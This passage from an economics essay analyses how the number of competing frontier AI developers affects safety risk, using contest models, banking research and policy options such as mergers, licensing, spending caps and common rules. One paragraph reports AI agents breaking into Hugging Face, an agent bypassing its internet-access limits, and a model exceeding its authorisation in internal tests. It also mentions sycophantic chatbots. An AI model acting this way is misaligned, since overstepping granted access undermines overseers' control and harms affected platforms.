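The two developers' costs show that they are competing for more than today's market. Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion* gives OpenAI an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic an operating loss of $567 million. Together they spent about $38 billion to earn $27 billion, or 142% of their revenue. Contestants in a share contest with r = 1 would not normally spend more than the whole prize. Some of the $38 billion pays for serving customers, but much of the rest makes sense only if the prize is a future market.

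Anthropic's plans suggest that the prize could be something other than market share. Its core business plan, as thezvi reads the S-1, is to have AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that believes this is in something closer to a race, even while it competes for market share by selling subscriptions. Adding a rival could then have different effects in the two contests, and no published accounts separate the spending on each.

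### Rivals that are also suppliers, customers and owners

Tullock's formula treats each firm's spending as a cost to that firm and income to no other firm in the contest. Anthropic, however, has committed $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft for cloud computing. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers compete with it through their own AI models and could favour those models. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

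Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them less reason to take its customers. If two equal firms compete for a market of 100 and one owns 10% of the other, the part-owner spends 22.4 instead of 25, and total spending falls from 50 to 47.4. A stake also makes the rival's success less bad for the owner, which lowers enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Eight firms with stakes in one another may therefore compete less fiercely than eight independent ones.

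### Do rivals change safety choices?

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements for dangerous capabilities if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

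Whether that reasoning is correct depends on how the hazards of different systems combine. Suppose a rival's system has a hazard of 0.10 and a careful developer's has 0.02. If only the most dangerous system counts, the careful developer can let its hazard rise to 0.10 and the overall hazard stays at 0.10. If the hazards add, the same change raises the overall hazard from 0.12 to 0.20.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that some companies define acceptable risk by how much a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. Small increases can accumulate under such a rule. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, ten releases can multiply the hazard by 2.6 without any developer breaking its policy.

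In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence that rivals affect a safety commitment, though not necessarily conduct, since Anthropic might never have had to pause under the old pledge. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but thezvi interprets the S-1 to mean that it will not slow down alone.

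Other events in 2026 show developers accepting delays while their rivals kept selling. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised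 to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Freedom Bunker blames OpenAI's fall from nearly 60% of business spending to the mid-30s on the cool reception of GPT-6.2, which came out later in the autumn, and thezvi considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 the best model available at the time. The delays may therefore not have caused the fall. They are weak evidence that competition leaves room for caution, because both companies had already had serious incidents. But they do show that a developer can stop for some weeks and keep most of its revenue, which a team in a strict race could not count on.

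Competition can also reward safety. When companies switched models in 2024, they most often cited security and safety (46%), slightly ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%), according to a Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024). These buyers were probably thinking mostly of their own data and customers. Safety in that sense fits Tsoy's model, which does not cover a disaster that harms everyone.

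A disaster of that kind would still cost a developer money. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant similarly expects developers to want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Another participant considers competition a major reason chatbots tell users whatever they want to hear.

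How much this worries a developer depends on what else it has to lose. Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day on the stock market. Its cash in June and the $90 billion it planned to raise total about $220 billion, so its place in the AI market is worth about seven times everything else it owns. If that place is half of the market, its prize-to-survival ratio is about 14, not counting the lives of its owners and staff. In Polborn's formula, adding a fifth firm with this ratio makes the others more reckless, and each firm added from the sixth onwards makes them more careful. Google's ratio is lower because it has search and advertising to protect, but in Polborn's model the most eager firm sets the level of risk for all.

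Research on actual developers provides little evidence for checking these calculations. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether several developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but too few incidents are reported to tell how well the frameworks work. Fernández Domingos and Han also describe the direct empirical evidence on competition and safety as limited, so they ran an experiment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome, so researchers need to establish the effect of competition separately in each setting.

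### What economists found in banking

Economists have studied the same question in banking for decades, with far more data. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition had made American banks more reckless. Deposit insurance protects savers if a bank fails, so the bank can gamble with their money. The prospect of losing its future profits restrains it. Suppose a bank with capital of 5 can earn a safe 2, or take a gamble that earns 20 half the time and otherwise ruins it. The gamble is better on average if the bank's future profits are worth less than 11. Competition reduces those profits, just as an entrant reduces what each firm in Polborn's model has to lose. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that lenders thought them safer.

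Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model in which borrowers choose how much risk to take. Banks with little competition charge more for loans, and higher interest leads borrowers to choose riskier projects. More banks therefore mean cheaper loans and fewer defaults. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) later found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, both in the United States and in a large group of other countries.

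Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that cheaper loans, though less likely to default, leave a bank with less income to cover its losses. For example, a bank that makes 100 equal loans, pays 3% on its deposits and recovers half of any loan that defaults can absorb eleven defaults without losing money if it charges 10%, but only five if it charges 6%. In their model, adding banks to a concentrated market first lowers the risk of failure, then raises it once there are many banks.

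All three theories describe profit-seeking banks, but they disagree because each makes different assumptions about who chooses the risk and what absorbs the losses. Who chooses the risk also matters for AI if customers decide how much an AI system may do without supervision. A lower price might lead them to use it more widely, or leave them more money for checking its work, and the contest models leave out both effects. Banking researchers could compare thousands of banks, many of which failed, whereas only a handful of firms develop frontier AI, and none has yet caused the kind of disaster that the models describe.

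## Would fewer developers mean less risk?

A government that believes competition makes AI more dangerous could try to reduce the number of developers by encouraging mergers or licensing only a few firms. In both race models and models of a shared market, one developer would usually take less risk than two, but the models differ on whether three would take less than four. A government could also limit spending or impose the same speed limit on every developer, which may reduce risk more than removing a rival would.

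### From one developer to two

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much danger a second firm can add. They prove that two firms go no further than the point where the percentage gain from continuing alone no longer exceeds the hazard. They also prove that the leader always goes at least as far as a monopolist, their term for a firm whose rival never made any progress.

The proof assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. Whichever firm stops last therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The two firms won't stop together before the monopolist would, because either would do better by continuing alone.

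In one of the paper's examples, a firm's market grows with its own technology at a rate of 30% a year, and its share of that market is proportional to e^(years of development). The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The leader then stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 years, so the chance of a disaster is between 44% and 78%.

The monopolist in this example can still take some customers from a backward rival. A firm that had every customer from the start would stop after about one year, when the hazard reached 30%, and the chance of a disaster would be 22%. The second firm therefore at least roughly doubles the danger.

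Fudenberg and Koh claim less about contests with more than two firms. In the example, their upper limit rises from 3.5 years with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.3 with five, but they prove the lower limit only for two. A third firm therefore raises the limit on how far firms might go, but nobody has shown that it makes them go further.

They also consider a hazard that rises with the number of firms still developing. The upper limit then depends on the hazard that a single active firm creates, because the last firm to stop faces only that hazard. They conjecture that one firm's exit could encourage the others to develop further, since continuing becomes safer for them.

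Even going from two firms to one does not always reduce risk. In the later model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can also pause and resume. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 15%, that safety research moves half as fast as development can, and that the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Racing is then an equilibrium if the hazard is at most 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least 2.5% a year.

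If the two firms merged and kept both products level, the merged firm would earn more by racing when the hazard was below 2.5% and more by keeping pace when it was higher. Below 2.5%, the merger would change nothing because the rivals would race too. Between 2.5% and 10%, it would prevent a race that the rivals might otherwise get into. Above 10%, the rivals have reason to slow down without merging.

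### From two developers to five

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives numerical estimates for larger industries in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and its customers. More capability research brings a lab to that endpoint sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

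The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives before its rivals is more likely to win it. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards speed. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were tied.

To find how fast labs go, consider one lab that could arrive a month earlier. In the formulas below, r is the monthly discount rate, not decisiveness, and π is the prize as a fraction of the whole industry's value, not the prize-to-survival ratio. Arriving earlier is worth r because the lab receives its money sooner. It also improves the lab's chance of winning, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N as a fraction of what the lab expects to have. The lab's total gain from the month is therefore

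r + κ(N − 1)π/N

The month also adds hazard, but Gan assumes that each lab's research causes only one Nth of the industry's total. A lab therefore weighs its gain against an Nth of the hazard that the industry would save if every lab took a month longer. It accepts a month's delay only if that whole saving is at least N times its own gain:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls this the hurdle. With three labs, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, it is 8.3%, so a lab will accept a month's delay only if it reduces total hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule delayed all the labs together, no lab's odds would change and each would take all of the hazard into account, so the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%.

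The table shows results under this assumption and under another, in which each lab adds a fixed hazard. Gan gives the hurdle for the second case. The figures marked "about" are estimates that combine this hurdle with Gan's published results on research and hazard.

| Number of labs | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe | Research if each lab adds its own hazard | Chance of catastrophe if each lab adds its own hazard |
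|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | about 34% | about 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | about 43% | about 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | about 34% | about 87% |

If each lab adds its own hazard, research per lab peaks at three labs and then falls. The earlier formula for the number of firms at which danger peaks, 1 + √(1 + prize-to-survival ratio), also gives three here, because the prize is worth three times each lab's other value. In Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, total risk still rises with every added lab, because the extra labs add more hazard than the others remove by slowing down. Gan does not claim that this holds in general.

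The first assumption produces most of the acceleration in the left half of the table. A lab's gain from arriving a month earlier barely depends on the number of labs. It is 2.5% with two labs, 2.75% with three, 2.7% with four and 2.5% with five. The hurdle more than doubles, from 5% to 12.5%, because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the hazard. But the assumption implies that adding a fourth lab makes the other three labs' research less dangerous. Although this helps isolate the incentive, as Gan intends, it seems a poor description of what happens when a real lab enters.

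None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 18-month duration and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three competing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that split. The row for three labs is therefore an input, and the model's only results are how the other rows differ from it.

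Those changes are sensitive to κ, which sets how strongly the contest rewards speed. If κ is half as large, three labs spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%, lower than with two labs at the original κ. If κ is twice as large, three labs already spend the maximum of 95%. And if full-speed development took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would lead three labs to spend 50%. How much customers reward arriving early matters at least as much as whether there are two labs or three.

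### Would developers merge?

Huck, Konrad and Müller studied in 2002 when firms gain by merging in a contest. In a share contest with r = 1 (decisiveness again) and n equal firms, two firms earn 2V/n² between them before a merger. Afterwards the merged firm is one of n − 1 equal firms and earns V/(n − 1)². The merger pays only if n is three or less. For a market of V = 100:

| Firms before the merger | Joint profit of two firms before | Profit of the merged firm | Total spending before | Total spending after |
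|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 25 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 75 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.25 | 80 | 75 |

If two of four developers merge, their combined spending falls from 37.5 to 22.2, and their combined market share falls from a half to a third. The other two each raise their spending from 18.75 to 22.2, and their profits rise from 6.25 to 11.1 each. Each developer would therefore rather see two others merge than merge itself, so merely permitting mergers may not lead to any until only three developers remain.

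Fixed costs can make a merger profitable. With a fixed cost of 4, two of five firms would lose 1.75 by merging but save 4 by running one operation instead of two. However, a new firm could then enter and break even, bringing the number back to five and wiping out the gain. Mergers reduce the number of developers for long only if something else keeps newcomers out.

A merger can also make the merged firm more careful by giving it more to lose. In the simple contest from the comparison of race models and share contests, with three equal developers and a prize-to-survival ratio of 0.1, if two developers merge and pool their other assets, the merged firm's ratio is 0.05. When every system counts, the total hazard falls from 0.065 to 0.032, compared with 0.048 if one of the three had closed. When only the most dangerous system counts, the hazard rises slightly, from 0.022 to 0.024, because the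 outsider is now the more eager firm and gains more from each improvement when it has only one rival.

This effect is separate from that of pooling chips and staff, which makes consolidation safer in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In practice, the merged firm might also keep both products on sale. It would then have more to lose than either firm had, but there would be as many dangerous systems as before.

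### Limits on entry

Suppose that a government licenses three developers in a market where five would otherwise compete. With V = 100 and r = 1, total spending falls from 80 to 66.7. In the simple contest with a prize-to-survival ratio of 0.1, the limit has different effects on the three kinds of risk:

- If every system counts, the total hazard falls by about 18%.
- If only the winner's system counts, it falls by about 17%.
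- If only the most dangerous system counts, it rises by about 37%.

In the last case, the limit would raise the chance of disaster only from 1.6% to 2.2%, so the harm from a mistaken limit would be smaller than the benefit from a correct one. This comparison depends on the stakes and on the firms settling on the least risky equilibrium. With a prize-to-survival ratio of 10, the limit would slightly lower the chance of disaster even in the last case, from 41% to 40%.

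Licences are valuable, so firms would compete for them. With a fixed cost of 4, each of the three licensed developers earns 7.1 after all its costs, so the three licences are together worth 21.3. If firms spent that whole amount on lobbying, their total spending would equal the value of the market, with 66.7 spent on competing, 12 on fixed costs and 21.3 on lobbying. Tullock's contest was originally meant to describe this problem. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

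Who receives the licences may matter as much as how many are issued. A lobbying contest favours the firms that value a licence most, and in Polborn's model those firms set the level of risk for everyone.

### Limits on spending

A cap on spending seems to address the problem directly, but in an all-pay auction it can raise the total. In the earlier example from Che and Gale's 1998 work, a cap of 24 does so for two firms that value the market at 100 and 50. The size of the cap matters a great deal:

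- A cap between 25 and 50 leaves the average total at 37.5.
- A cap just below 25 raises it to almost 50.
- A cap below 18.75 lowers it.

A cap of 24 raises the firms' total spending, but it lowers the higher of the two firms' efforts from an average of 29.2 to a constant 24. If hazard is proportional to effort and only the winner's system is hazardous, the cap makes the world safer. It makes the world more dangerous only if the loser's system is hazardous too, for example because the loser also releases its product or because training the system is dangerous.

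In a share contest, a cap lowers each firm's spending but lets more firms enter. When the market is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 4, five firms enter and spend 16 each. If each may spend no more than 10, seven firms enter, and total spending falls only from 80 to 70. With five firms, it would have fallen to 50. The cap therefore works well if danger comes from the largest project, which shrinks by more than a third, and less well if danger comes from the sum of all projects.

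Developers could also respond to a cap by taking chips away from customers. Suppose a rule halved the computing power of each of the three labs in Gan's scenario at every date. Each lab could then raise the share of its computing power it uses for research from 50% to the maximum of 95%, so it would do nearly as much research as before. By the model's equations, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 74%. Cutting computing power to a quarter would lower the chance to about 65%.

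These figures probably understate what a cap would achieve. Gan's labs lose no revenue when they turn customers away, whereas a real company that needs subscription revenue would hesitate to do so. On the other hand, the cap doesn't harm safety research in the model, because safety learning there depends on the fraction of computing power spent on it, not the amount, but a real cap might. A cap on spending also leaves a developer free to get ahead by dropping precautions.

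### One careful developer or one rule for all

Gan also compares a slowdown by one lab with a common rule that binds all three. The rule sets the research share that maximizes the labs' combined expected value, which excludes what customers gain from better AI and what people outside the labs would lose in a disaster. The table shows the results for three labs, with the two-lab case for comparison.

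| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs compete freely | 75% |
| One lab slows almost to a halt and the others respond | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety research instead of 5% | 54% |
| Two labs compete instead of three | 53% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

When one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of what the rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. A milder pledge by one lab, to stay at 10%, achieves 30% of what the same limit would achieve for all labs. Slowing one lab almost to a halt reduces risk nearly as much as removing a lab.

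The number of labs also affects how rivals respond to restraint. If one lab slows down a little, the others have better odds of winning. They then have more to lose, which is a reason for caution, but they may also gain more from another month's lead. Gan shows that with N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. If the prize is worth three times that value, a single rival slows down, two rivals do not respond to a small change, and three or more would speed up if they could. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are few labs.

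The common rule lowers the risk much more because it removes both reasons for speed. No lab loses ground to another, and together the labs take all the hazard into account. If the contest stopped rewarding speed but each lab still took only a third of the hazard into account, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If the contest continued but each lab took into account all the hazard of its own research, the chance would be 33%. Making a lab bear more of the damage it may cause would therefore lower the risk even if the number of rivals stayed the same.

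The 6% figure depends on an extreme policy in which labs spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. The period would then last 69 months instead of 18. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout, so by the end 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than all it had at the start. If this growth slowed, the period would last much longer under the same policy.

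The least drastic common rule in the table, with a delay of at most a year, gives a slightly lower risk than going from three labs to two. Such a rule may be easier to reverse than a merger, but it would need enforcement, because a lab at the common research level could still improve its odds by secretly speeding up. Gan also notes that a common rule raises questions under competition law, and suggests treating agreements about the pace of research or safety differently from agreements about prices or output.

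The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so it is not a rule of this kind. If the audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the labs in Gan's model would respond by raising the share used for research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs used the same share for safety under a common rule.

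### If developers published everything

A government could also leave the number of developers alone and stop any of them from getting ahead. In Gan's ideal case, every lab publishes its capability findings at once, and all of them work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so its odds of winning don't change. It also bears the full effect of its own research, because that research changes the shared hazard in the same proportion as the lab's own arrival.

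In this model, once no developer can keep a discovery to itself, the hurdle is r regardless of the number of developers, the same as under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

Real publication would fall well short of that ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some of its research private again has a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, and make it cheaper for new developers to enter. Gan's result assumes that all the labs share a single hazard. If each newcomer instead released a system with its own flaws, publication could slow progress at the frontier and still increase the number of dangerous systems in use.
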